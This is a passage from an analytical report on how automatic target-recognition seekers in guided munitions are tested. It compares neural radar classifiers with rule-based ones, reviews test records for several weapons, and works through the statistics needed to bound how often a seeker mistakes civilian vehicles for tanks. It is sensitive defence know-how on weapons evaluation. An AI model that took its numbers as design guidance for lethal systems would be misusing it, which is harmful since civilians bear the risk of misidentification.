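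None of the recent experiments ran a template matcher on the same changed images, so they do not show that neural classifiers lose more accuracy than rule-based seekers would. The nearest comparison in the MSTAR literature is English's test on an unfamiliar T-72, in which the learned classifier HNeT beat the baseline by 6 points. Templates made from real images can include the background too, but an engineer can crop a template to the vehicle's outline and be sure the ground is gone.

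### From simulated images to measured ones

Armed forces seldom have thousands of radar images of an adversary's vehicles, so developers often train classifiers on simulated images. The standard test of this approach uses SAMPLE, an Air Force Research Laboratory collection that pairs measured radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulations place each vehicle on a uniform rough surface, so the ground looks different from that in the measured images.

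Melzer and colleagues trained their networks on MSTAR's measured images and then, separately, on SAMPLE's simulated ones, and tested both versions on measured images. Three of the 53 networks show how widely the results varied:

| Network | Measured to measured (MSTAR) | Simulated to measured (SAMPLE) | Simulated to measured, after automated tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.3 | 79.3 | 93.6 |
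| ResNet34 | 97.4 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| SENet154 | 98.3 | 17.2 | 92.0 |

VGG16 and SENet154 had the same score on MSTAR but differed by 62 points on SAMPLE. The two collections contain partly different vehicles, so the gap between MSTAR and SAMPLE scores does not measure simulation error alone. The results do show that a score on familiar data is a poor way to choose between networks that will face unfamiliar data.

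Tuning removed most of the loss, and the best network reached 96.9%. But the team made as many as 1,200 attempts per network and chose the settings by their scores on the test images, so they warn that overfitting is likely. A programme with no measured images of the target could not tune this way.

SAMPLE is also an easy test, because its makers closely matched the computer models to the actual vehicles. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports results on a slightly harder version, in which the vehicles were imperfectly centred and the models of the T-72 and BMP-2 did not match the real ones. The best accuracy among the published methods fell by about 41 points, to 49%. Randomly shifting the images during training raised it to 66%. Three-quarters of the training data still came from models that matched the real vehicles. A developer working from photographs of a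 foreign tank could not count on such a match.

In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues from the French defence ministry and the company Scalian used ordinary downloaded 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, without trying to match them to the vehicles in the test. They trained a classifier only on simulated images, randomly varying the ground clutter, sensor noise, resolution and vehicle position. It scored 86% on MSTAR's measured images, compared with 71% for an earlier attempt on the same collection.

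This 86% may be a better measure of vehicle recognition than the usual 99%. The network never trained on images of MSTAR's fields, so it could not have learned which vehicle stood on which patch of ground.

The same team found that the ground affects even how the vehicle appears in the image. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle's sides and the surface beneath it, and a rougher surface changes the pattern of bright points. When the training images did not allow for this, accuracy fell by more than 4 percentage points. Cutting away the background would not help, because the effect appears on the vehicle itself. Camus and colleagues instead simulated 30 ground surfaces for each image, 648,000 images in all, and accuracy rose to 87%.

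### The Air Force account of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military example, a recent, unpublished test of an experimental targeting model. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy in the second case at perhaps 25%.

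The 90% in the often-repeated fall from 90% to 25% may never have been a measured score. Military Times describes it as the system's rating of its own confidence, and quotes Simpson as calling the system "confidently wrong". If that is right, the classifier's scores did not indicate that conditions had changed. Neither account gives the number of images, the type of sensor or the method of scoring. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change caused the poor performance.

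The size of the error in the Air Force account is believable. Shaya's networks, trained at 15° and tested at 60°, scored 22%, although they were classifying 40 vehicles and used a single radar. An authority could reasonably cite the Air Force account as a reason to test classifiers at angles other than those used in training, but could not use the 25% figure as an estimate for any other seeker.

### How far wider training helps

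Developers reasonably reply that the networks failed on conditions missing from their training, and that the solution is to include those conditions. The ATRNet-STAR figures support this. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X scored below 20% on new scenes but about 96% when their training images included every scene and every angle. The French results also support it, as does *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, in which Kreucher trained more than thirty network designs on SAMPLE's simulated images. Preparing the images in ways suited to radar usually gave higher accuracy than the simple scaling used for photographs. One such method kept only the 400 brightest pixels and sorted them into six levels, so that a few very bright points did not dominate the training.

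The reply works for conditions that developers can identify and collect images of, but it has drawbacks. When Shaya kept the number of images fixed, adding more angles did not improve accuracy at an angle that was still missing, and sometimes reduced it, because each angle then had fewer images. The experiment did not test much larger collections, which might give different results. The French classifier also needs 100 network passes for each answer, because it averages five networks over 20 shifted copies of each image. A ground station could easily do this, but it might be too much for a munition with a small processor and seconds to decide.

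Training on more radar data is not enough either. SARATR-X had far more radar training than ConvNeXt, yet in Shaya's tests it identified vehicles from the background alone 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and it did not solve the problem of changed scenes. The two networks scored nearly the same on whole images in familiar conditions, so the usual test would not have revealed this difference. A customer could ask for background-only and vehicle-only scores as well as the main score, which would take two extra training runs.

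### How often conditions change in war

A shift experiment measures how much accuracy falls when a condition changes, but not how often the change will occur. Take the ConvNeXt network that scored 96.8% on its training scenes and 22.8% on new ones, and let u be the share of wartime encounters that take place in unfamiliar scenes:

expected accuracy = (1 − u) × 96.8% + u × 22.8%

The result is 93% if u is 5% and 60% if u is 50%. The experiment supplies both percentages but does not measure u, which depends on the location of the war, the season and how the enemy hides its vehicles. Testers can estimate u for a defined area by surveying the ground, but an enemy who learns that a seeker performs badly among buildings has a strong reason to park there. Radar classifiers are also vulnerable to deliberate deception, which Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues consider unacceptable where safety is at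 stake (*ARMOR*, 2026).

The same limit applies to a rule-based seeker. Its detection rate against camouflaged vehicles cannot be used to estimate how many vehicles will be camouflaged, but its engineers at least know that they need that estimate. The developers of a neural classifier may not know which conditions' frequencies to estimate until a test shows which conditions matter.

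## Captive-carry flights and live firings: how signature seekers were tested

Armed forces use captive-carry flights, tower tests and live firings to check whether the seeker works in the cold and vibration under a wing, whether the bomb reaches the right field, and whether its warhead stops a tank. Scored images cannot show any of this because they leave out most of the weapon.

### What each test measures and costs

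In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries the seeker over real vehicles with its sensor and software running, then returns with it. The test team can record the sensor data and every decision, including how close each one came to a threshold. StormBreaker, an American glide bomb also known as the Small Diameter Bomb II, made more than 2,260 target runs this way. *SDB II*, an entry in the fiscal 2018 annual report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports 483 hours of seeker operation without a breakdown, but gives no figure for how often the software picked the right object.

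Captive flights also reveal faults outside the seeker. After one exposed a weakness in the alternator that powers StormBreaker's fuze, engineers redesigned the alternator. But an aircraft cannot follow a bomb's final dive into the ground, and a weapon that stays on its rack does not go through the shocks of release.

A tower test assesses only the warhead. Engineers mount it above a parked vehicle and fire it along a chosen line, so they know where it will strike and can inspect the damage. The US Army did this for Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM), an artillery round that released two target-finding submunitions. DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, from the 1998 annual report, describes seven shots: three at 2S3 howitzers in running order, two at a 2S3 hull and turret holding fuel and live ammunition, and two at a T-72 tank. Such shots provide little evidence of whether the submunition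 would have found the vehicle by itself.

Only a live firing tests the whole chain from release to impact, and it destroys the weapon. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995), the Air Force spent $35 million to drop 35 of the weapons in the first phase of operational testing. It budgeted $85 million for 85 drops across all four phases, or $1 million a drop.

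Captive runs are far cheaper than live drops. Assuming an hour of flying cost $50,000 for the aircraft, crew and range, each StormBreaker run would have cost about $11,000. The programme flew more than 17 runs for every bomb it dropped. It fed data from the runs into a computer model of the weapon's flight and used the drops to check the model's predictions.

### The record of three weapons

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a cluster bomb that scatters 40 small projectiles over a column of vehicles. Each projectile scans the ground with an infrared sensor and fires a metal slug at anything with the heat signature of a running vehicle. A SADARM submunition spins as it falls, scans with millimetre-wave and infrared sensors, and fires downwards if its detection logic registers a target. If it finds none, it should destroy itself.

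StormBreaker flies towards a position that the launching aircraft or a third party sends by data link. Its seeker then finds the target and, according to DOT&E, identifies it if able, including whether a vehicle is wheeled or tracked. DOT&E does not explain how engineers built the classifier, so StormBreaker illustrates how testers work but is not evidence about hand-written rules.

The table draws on these reports, on DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, also from 1998, and on GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991).

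| | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | SADARM | StormBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive target runs | Planned for an improved sensor, no count given | None reported | More than 2,260 |
| Weapons used in operational test | 35 bombs (first phase, completed 1991) | 120 rounds, with 240 submunitions (1998) | 59 bombs (2018–19) |
| Targets | A model armoured force of tanks, carriers, artillery and trucks | Real armoured vehicles | Moving and static vehicles, boats |
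| Countermeasures | Several at once, to confuse the sensor and altimeter | Nets and earth banks | GPS jamming, with decoys and confusers in an earlier series |
| Result | In 27 live-warhead tests, about 60% more kills per pass than required, though 5 tests fell short | Too few kills, "not effective" | 45 reliable flights, 9 failures, 5 "no tests" |
| Attacks on false targets | No figure | No figure | No figure |
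| Average unit cost | $400,000 | $58,000 | No figure |

Each price is the total programme cost divided by the number of weapons planned. SADARM's lower price probably helps explain the size of its test, since 120 rounds at the average price come to about $7 million.

The row for false targets is the most important one for a neural classifier, but DOT&E's entries on the three weapons do not provide the data to fill it. The Air Force's requirement for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon gave testers little reason to count false targets. It listed tanks, armoured carriers and armoured artillery as primary targets and "trucks and other support vehicles" as secondary ones, so a projectile that fired at the warm engine of a farmer's lorry would have met the requirement.

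SADARM's testers surrounded their approved target array with other real armoured vehicles. They used hits on real vehicles as data on the warhead, which was sensible because each hit was so expensive to obtain. StormBreaker's developers, by contrast, added decoys and confusers to stress its classifier in a series of 31 drops called government confidence testing. Of these, 25 succeeded and 6 failed, but DOT&E does not separate the drops with confusers from the rest. It reports that the bomb engaged its target successfully, and correctly distinguished wheeled from tracked vehicles, in 19 of 22 guided test flights.

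A weapon's success rate in testing depends on how officials score the failures. The scoring board for StormBreaker's operational test recorded 45 reliable flights, 11 failures and 3 "no tests", which were drops spoiled by the test arrangements. DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal 2019 reclassifies two of the failures as no tests because a controller's experimental equipment had sent the bombs faulty guidance. The success rate is 80% by the board's count, 83% by DOT&E's, and 76% if all 59 drops are included. Only 43 of the bombs had to find a target with the radar and infrared sensors, because the other 16 flew to a laser spot or fixed coordinates.

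### Laying out a matrix of conditions

Testers plan these trials as a matrix, with one dimension for each condition that might matter. According to the Inspector General, the Air Force's matrix for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon listed seven release altitudes from 200 to 8,500 feet, six angles from level flight to a 45-degree dive, and three airspeeds. That makes 126 combinations before adding target type, weather, terrain or countermeasures. Some are impossible, such as a steep dive from 200 feet, but 35 bombs could not cover the rest.

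The Air Force concentrated on the tactic that its pilots preferred, a fast pass at low level:

| Release altitude | Drops in phase 1 | Drops planned for phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 700 feet | 25 | 2 |
| 701 to 3,000 feet | 7 | 8 |
| 3,001 to 10,000 feet | 3 | 0 |
| Above 10,000 feet | 0 | 0 |

The programme's formal baseline covered releases from 200 to 20,000 feet. GAO reported that the programme office would use a computer model for heights and speeds it had not tested in flight. Simulations showed that the weapon was generally less effective when released from greater heights. The office expected it to meet the requirement on average across the range, but a weapon can do that and still hardly work at some heights.

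A designed experiment spreads the drops more evenly. Suppose the customer for the invented glide bomb cares about four conditions, each with an easy and a hard setting: release height, ground, weather and camouflage netting. Testing every combination takes 16 drops. A half fraction, one of the factorial designs that Higdon recommended for recognition tests, takes eight:

| Drop | Height | Ground | Weather | Netting |
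|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Open | Clear | No |
| 2 | High | Open | Clear | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Wooded | Clear | Yes |
| 4 | High | Wooded | Clear | No |
| 5 | Low | Open | Rain | Yes |
| 6 | High | Open | Rain | No |
| 7 | Low | Wooded | Rain | No |
| 8 | High | Wooded | Rain | Yes |

Each setting occurs in four drops, each pair of settings in two, and each set of three in one. If the bomb always fails in rain over woodland, drops 7 and 8 both miss. Testers estimate the effect of netting by comparing the four drops with it to the four without. They do the same for the other three factors, so every bomb contributes to all four comparisons.

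With only eight of the 16 combinations tested, testers cannot separate the joint effect of height and woodland from that of rain and netting, because both produce the same pattern in the results. They also never try netting on its own, with everything else easy. If a fault appears only under one exact combination of all four settings, there is an even chance that they skipped it. A single miss may also come from a dud fuze. Captive flights help because the aircraft can fly all 16 combinations repeatedly, if the weather allows.

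### Why a known rule needs fewer tests

With a hand-written threshold, engineers can sometimes prove what happens between two test points. Take a simplified heat-sensing projectile that fires when its signal exceeds 3. A hot engine gives a signal of 16 from a height of 50 metres. As the height increases, the engine fills less of the sensor's view, and the signal falls with the square of the distance:

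s(h) = 16 × (50 / h)²

The signal is 4 at 100 metres, so the projectile fires at both 50 and 100 metres. The formula gives 7.1 at 75 metres, so the engineer doesn't need to use a projectile to confirm it. The engineer can also predict that the projectile will stop working at about 115 metres and run the next test there.

More generally, let s be the signal, K the threshold, and a and b two tested values of some condition. If s only rises or only falls between a and b, then for every x between them:

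s(x) ≥ the smaller of s(a) and s(b) > K

The argument also holds for several rules applied in sequence. Suppose a seeker accepts objects that appear between 5 and 9 metres long, and an object's apparent length only increases or only decreases as the viewing angle increases. If the object passes at two angles, it passes at every angle between them. This is still true with an added brightness rule, as long as brightness also changes in only one direction.

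Template matching is less consistent, because the match is best at the stored views and worse between them. But the engineer knows where the stored views are, so a tester can turn the vehicle to the least favourable angle. With 72 templates spaced evenly around a vehicle, that angle is 2.5 degrees from the nearest template.

The proof requires a physical quantity that changes in one direction and a rule that depends only on that quantity. A neural classifier's score need not move in one direction as height or angle changes, which is why Shaya's networks could do worse between two trained angles than at either one.

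Even for a hand-written rule, the proof covers only detection. Height and viewing angle have values between two test points, but no scale runs from a barn to a bus to a combine harvester, so a seeker that correctly ignores the first two may still attack the third. This reasoning therefore never justified sparse testing of misidentification, an issue that hardly came up for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon because its target list included trucks.

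### Failures outside the tested conditions

GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1993) reported that SADARM had failed the Army's reliability standards and was running almost seven years late. It did better in later trials, in which 26 submunitions scored 11 hits in 1994 and 18 scored 8 in 1996. In 1997 the Army tested it against nets, earth banks and foliage in weather from sun to snow, and DOT&E concluded that a working submunition above a target could find and destroy it in varied conditions.

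Those 1997 trials took place in varied weather, but gunners aimed using wind measurements from the target area, which troops in combat would not have. In the operational test in August 1998, soldiers used weather data from near their own guns, and wind over the targets carried some of the submunitions off course.

Wind was only one possible cause of the failure. The soldiers fired from 19.4 kilometres, compared with 15 in the 1997 trials. Submunition reliability was 0.73 at 15 kilometres but 0.44 at 18, a drop that alone would remove about 40% of the working submunitions. DOT&E also named countermeasures as a possible cause. Because several conditions changed at once, firing the 120 rounds showed that the weapon failed its requirement, but not how much the detection logic contributed.

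The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's list of conditions included release from high altitude, its weak point, but the Air Force had barely tested it there. During the 1991 Gulf War, ground fire and anti-aircraft guns pushed many pilots above the heights that suited their unguided bombs, which gave wind more time to move the bombs as they fell. In 1996 DOT&E found the Sensor Fuzed Weapon effective only from low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. The Air Force's remedy was a tail kit, at about $37,000 each, that corrects for wind. The kit delivers the projectiles to the right place but does not change the rule they use to recognize targets.

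In two early tests, F-16s carried Sensor Fuzed Weapons in pairs, and one of each pair failed to open. In a preliminary analysis, the test manager blamed unusual air currents that shook the aircraft's release unit, a cause nobody would have predicted by studying the infrared logic.

StormBreaker comes closest to a failure of the seeker itself. DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal 2017 reports that the weapon performed well against moving vehicles but had difficulty with static ones in some conditions. Three of the anomalies found in confidence testing involved static targets, even though the programme had already flown its 2,260 captive runs. Two bombs also missed because the algorithm that steers towards a laser spot could not handle a moving target. Any test plan would obviously include both static and moving targets, yet the programme found these problems by dropping bombs. It then changed the software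 and carried out more drops.

### The case for testing neural seekers the same way

In all of these trials, evaluators recorded whether the bomb hit the vehicle, and they did not need to know why it hit or missed. On that reasoning, a programme could replace the seeker's rule with a neural network and keep the ranges, the target arrays and the scoring.

The record gives this argument considerable support. SADARM's engineers had access to their own detection logic and still needed 120 rounds to discover that the weapon did not work under realistic conditions. DOT&E counted nine failures in StormBreaker's operational test. Six came from a gyroscope, a damaged seeker dome, electrical transients and cryptographic software, and only three came from the algorithms or the seeker. A neural seeker would need the same domes and gyroscopes, and test drops would reveal the same faults in them.

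Authorities have also accepted test results as evidence for a seeker without publicly describing how it works. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* reports that Air Combat Command approved StormBreaker for the F-15E in September 2020, after 59 operational drops. The Navy has since declared it operational on the Super Hornet, according to Mobility Engineering's *Navy F/A-18 Clears Initial Operational Capability for Stormbreaker Munition*.

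By contrast, a National Academies committee advising the Department of the Air Force argued in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that test processes that had worked well for most of the department's weapons for 70 years fail when applied to AI. The committee was certain that fielded models would meet conditions absent from their training data. It objected to strictly separating developmental from operational testing, because developers have to retrain models as conditions change. It also held that testing has to continue after the weapon is fielded, with equipment that records the model's failures and sends the data back.

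"Fail" is too strong a word for the firings themselves, because a hit or a miss in a drop is as informative for a neural seeker as it would be for SADARM. The committee's case is stronger for conditions the drops did not test. Testers of threshold logic could fire few weapons because they had a reason to trust the seeker under those conditions. The outcome argument justifies the firings but does not supply that reason. Nor does it establish how many error-free trials would make up for its absence, which is a question for statistics.

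Retraining makes the shortage worse. After a change to the network, the old drops still show that the dome and the fuze work, but their classification results apply only to the old network. Captive recordings remain more useful because a test team can run the new network on all the stored sensor data and compare its outputs with the old ones without new flights.

A programme with a neural seeker would therefore do better to expand captive flight testing than to copy the old ratio of captive runs to drops. StormBreaker's 2,260 runs would give about 18 for each of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's 126 combinations of height, angle and speed, but only about two for each of the 1,024 combinations possible with ten two-setting conditions.

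Captive flight can also fill the empty row in the table. Since the aircraft releases nothing, it can carry the seeker over ordinary roads, farms and towns, where every vehicle that the software declares to be an enemy tank is an error. A few hundred hours of such flights would expose the network to far more kinds of truck and tractor than a test range could provide. However, these would be the vehicles of the country that did the testing, and the weapon would have to work among another country's.

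## How many trials it takes to bound a misidentification rate

The customer for the invented glide bomb wants its seeker to mistake no more than 2% of trucks and tractors for tanks. Ignoring 20 trucks in a test wouldn't show that the seeker meets this limit, because a seeker that mistakes one truck in ten for a tank would also ignore all 20 about 12% of the time. A run of correct decisions can rule out high error rates but can't show that the rate is zero. The more trials in the run, the lower the rates it can rule out.

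### The zero-error test

Let p be the misidentification rate. The seeker gets any single non-target right with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The team wants to reject any seeker with a rate of p or worse, so it makes n large enough that such a seeker would rarely get through. If C is the confidence that the customer asks for, the condition is:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

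Taking logarithms gives the number of error-free trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials. At this confidence, 3/p is a good approximation. A team that allows one error needs more trials, because it has to add the chance of exactly one error, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), to the left side of the condition.

| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
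|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The 95% confidence level means that a seeker with a true misidentification rate of 1% or more would pass the 299 trials at most 5% of the time. The chance that a seeker that has passed has a rate below 1% can differ from 95%, because it also depends on which rates were likely before the test.

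The team also has to choose its column in advance. If it plans 299 trials, records an error and then carries on to 473, a seeker with a rate of exactly 1% gets two chances to pass and would pass 7.6% of the time. A good seeker can also fail. With a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, it would make at least one error in 299 trials 26% of the time.

Live firings alone cannot supply enough trials. Twenty error-free firings bound the rate only below about 14%, and the 299 needed for a 1% bound would cost about $300 million at the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's $1 million a drop. Captive flights can supply more trials. If each of StormBreaker's 2,260 captive runs had presented a different confuser and the seeker had misidentified none of them, the bound would have been about 0.13%.

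### The bound applies to one mix of conditions

The formula assumes that the team draws its non-targets at random from the mix that the weapon will meet. A seeker might mistake every combine harvester for a tank but make no other errors. If harvesters are one in 200 of the vehicles around the test range, its misidentification rate there is 0.5%, within a limit of 1%. A random sample of 299 of those vehicles would contain no harvesters 22% of the time, and the seeker would then pass without an error. In a grain district in August, where one vehicle in ten might be a harvester, its misidentification rate would be 10%.

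The customer can guard against this by setting a limit for each cell of the test matrix. Twenty kinds of civilian vehicle, five look-down angles and two kinds of ground make 200 cells. At 299 trials each, the team needs 59,800 error-free trials to bound every cell at 1%.

Even then, each bound has its own 5% risk of being wrong. If all 200 cells had a true rate of 1%, about ten would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, the team could divide the 5% risk equally among the cells, which raises the requirement to 826 trials a cell, or 165,200 in total. A seeker with a true rate of 0.1% in every cell would make about 60 errors in the original 59,800 trials, so hardly any real seeker could pass a plan that allows no errors.

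A looser limit for single cells is more practical. With 29 error-free trials in each cell, or 5,800 in total, the team can bound every cell at 10% and the average across the matrix at about 0.05%. These trials would expose the harvester fault but could easily miss a kind of vehicle that the seeker misidentifies 3% of the time.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

A team might hope to reach 10,000 trials by filming. If the seeker passes over trucks 50 times and records 200 frames on each pass, it makes 10,000 decisions. But a truck that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like a tank in the next, so the decisions are not independent. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

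effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each pass, and r is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same pass. If r is 0, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in another more likely. If r is 1, the seeker gets either every frame of a pass right or every frame wrong. The last column gives the bound if the seeker makes no errors.

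| Correlation r | Effective trials from 10,000 frames | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 913 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a team that counted every frame would claim a bound 100 times tighter than its evidence supports. The correction is approximate, because statisticians derived it for the spread of an estimated rate and not for runs without errors. A team with no errors also has no data to estimate their correlation. It could use a figure from an earlier version of the seeker that did make errors, but it is safer to set r to 1 and count passes. Even then, 50 passes provide less evidence than 50 independent trials if they all cover the same five trucks on the same afternoon.

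Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that meets one tends to meet more. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, or operating conditions can steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

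One study found that if an assessor suspects even slightly that test outcomes are positively correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence. In its example, the assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Confidence rises at first, then falls, because a very long run without failure becomes evidence that the tests are too easy or that whoever checks the answers is missing the failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence against correlation.

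The eventual fall does not occur if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults. Salako and Zhao accept this for a simple reactor protection system, but not for self-driving cars that rely on machine learning. A rule-based seeker would not automatically meet this condition either, because code without faults can still apply a rule that a farm truck satisfies.

### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

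Civil aviation requires far lower failure rates than any in these tables. The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

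Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version failed once in a million inputs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. A developer could similarly put two neural classifiers in a seeker and require them to agree, but two networks trained on the same images could easily make the same mistakes, so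 multiplying their error rates would give a figure that is much too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. An observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. They also showed that debugging soon brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

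Self-driving cars are a more recent parallel. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-error formula to calculate that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a fatality to match this rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound those rates.

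Butler and Finelli found that very low rates become testable if a system makes few decisions and each test runs much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts ten times a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that acts once a day would need 1.3 years. A seeker partly fits this description because it makes few attack decisions in its life and a computer can replay recorded scenes quickly. But each trial still needs a new scene, and somebody has to establish what was in it.

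### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-error formula treats the seeker as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief, based on earlier evidence, and update it with the results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version for self-driving cars. The assessor states only one belief, a probability θ that the error rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of rates consistent with that belief. After n error-free trials, the probability that the rate is below the required limit p is at least:

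θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a limit of 1% and a goal of 0.1%. The number of error-free trials needed to reach 95% depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 0.1% | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who was 90% sure that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who was 10% sure would need 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, also suggests that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

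In the first row, though, most of the confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the seeker beats the goal needs only a little more evidence to be 95% sure that it meets a limit ten times looser. A developer might justify that 90% by citing a record of successful seekers. After n successes in n projects, with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). To claim 90%, a developer would need eight successes out of eight, all with seekers similar to the new one. Few companies have built eight neural seekers, and counting each one as a success would require evidence that its misidentification rate was below 0.1%.

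Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could also come from a simple backup safety system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is more promising for a car, which can brake to a stop, than for a shell with four seconds of flight left.

They also extended the method to a system that moves to a new environment. Suppose the seeker has passed its 83 trials on vehicles at home, and the assessor is 99% sure that the vehicles abroad are no harder to recognise. Their formula then requires 24 further error-free trials abroad. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it requires 218. The strong prior belief applied only to the home environment, so it helps much less when the assessor doubts that the two environments are alike. Retraining raises a similar doubt about whether the new version is as good as the old one.

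### Choosing harder trials on purpose

Random sampling wastes most of its trials on easy vehicles. With importance sampling, the team deliberately tests difficult cases more often than they occur, then gives each result less weight to correct for this:

estimated rate = (1 / n) × Σ (share in the field / share in the test) × error

Each error counts as 1 and each correct decision as 0. Suppose one in 200 vehicles in the field is a harvester, and the team makes harvesters half of a 300-vehicle test. Each harvester then has a weight of 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. If the seeker misidentifies 30 of the 150 harvesters and none of the other vehicles, the estimated rate is 30 × 0.01 / 300, or 0.1%. A random sample of 300 would have contained one or two harvesters and would probably have produced no errors.

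The method helps only where the team already suspects a problem. The other 150 vehicles represent 99.5% of those in the field, and testing them gives a bound of about 2%, which is looser than the 1% from 300 random trials. For a hand-written rule, the team knows to oversample vehicles close to the length and brightness limits. For a neural classifier, it can choose vehicles whose scores came close to the attack threshold in earlier tests, but this would miss an untested type that the network confidently classifies as a tank.

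In adaptive test selection, the team uses each result to decide what to test next. If the seeker ignores a truck at a look-down angle of 15 degrees and attacks it at 47, the team tries 31. Each trial halves the gap, so after five the team knows to within one degree where the behavior changes. This assumes that the behavior changes only once between the two angles, which is not guaranteed with a neural classifier.

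Searches of this kind find faults in far fewer trials than random sampling, but their results cannot be used in the zero-error formula. A search that finds no errors may reflect a good seeker or a poor search. A sensible team would search first, fix the faults it found, and then calculate the bound from a fresh random sample the developers have not seen.

### What rate a weapon needs

A weapon does not have to meet an airliner's safety target. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Armed forces have to trade protection from the enemy, which sophisticated technology provides, against protection from the system's own faults, which calls for simple, conservative designs. This argument is reasonable when applied to a pilot, who bears the risk of a fault but also benefits from the technology. It is weaker for a farmer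 whose truck might be mistaken for a target, because the farmer only bears the risk.

The limit should instead depend on how many vehicles the weapon will examine. Suppose an air force drops 1,000 of the glide bombs, and each examines 20 civilian vehicles before it reaches a tank. If its errors are independent, the results are:

| Misidentification rate | Bombs that attack a civilian vehicle | Error-free trials to show the rate is lower |
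|---|---|---|
| 1% | 182 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 29,956 |

A limit of 1% would allow almost one bomb in five to attack a civilian vehicle. A limit of 0.1% or 0.01% would be easier to defend, and a programme with many captive flights and a good supply of different vehicles could test for either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators did not let operators assume a failure rate below 0.01% per demand for safety-critical software.

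The airliner results are therefore not a decisive objection to testing seekers. The task is difficult because each cell needs its own set of trials. To bound the misidentification rate at 0.1% in each of 200 cells, the team would need 599,000 independent trials without an error.

### The same arithmetic for a hand-written rule

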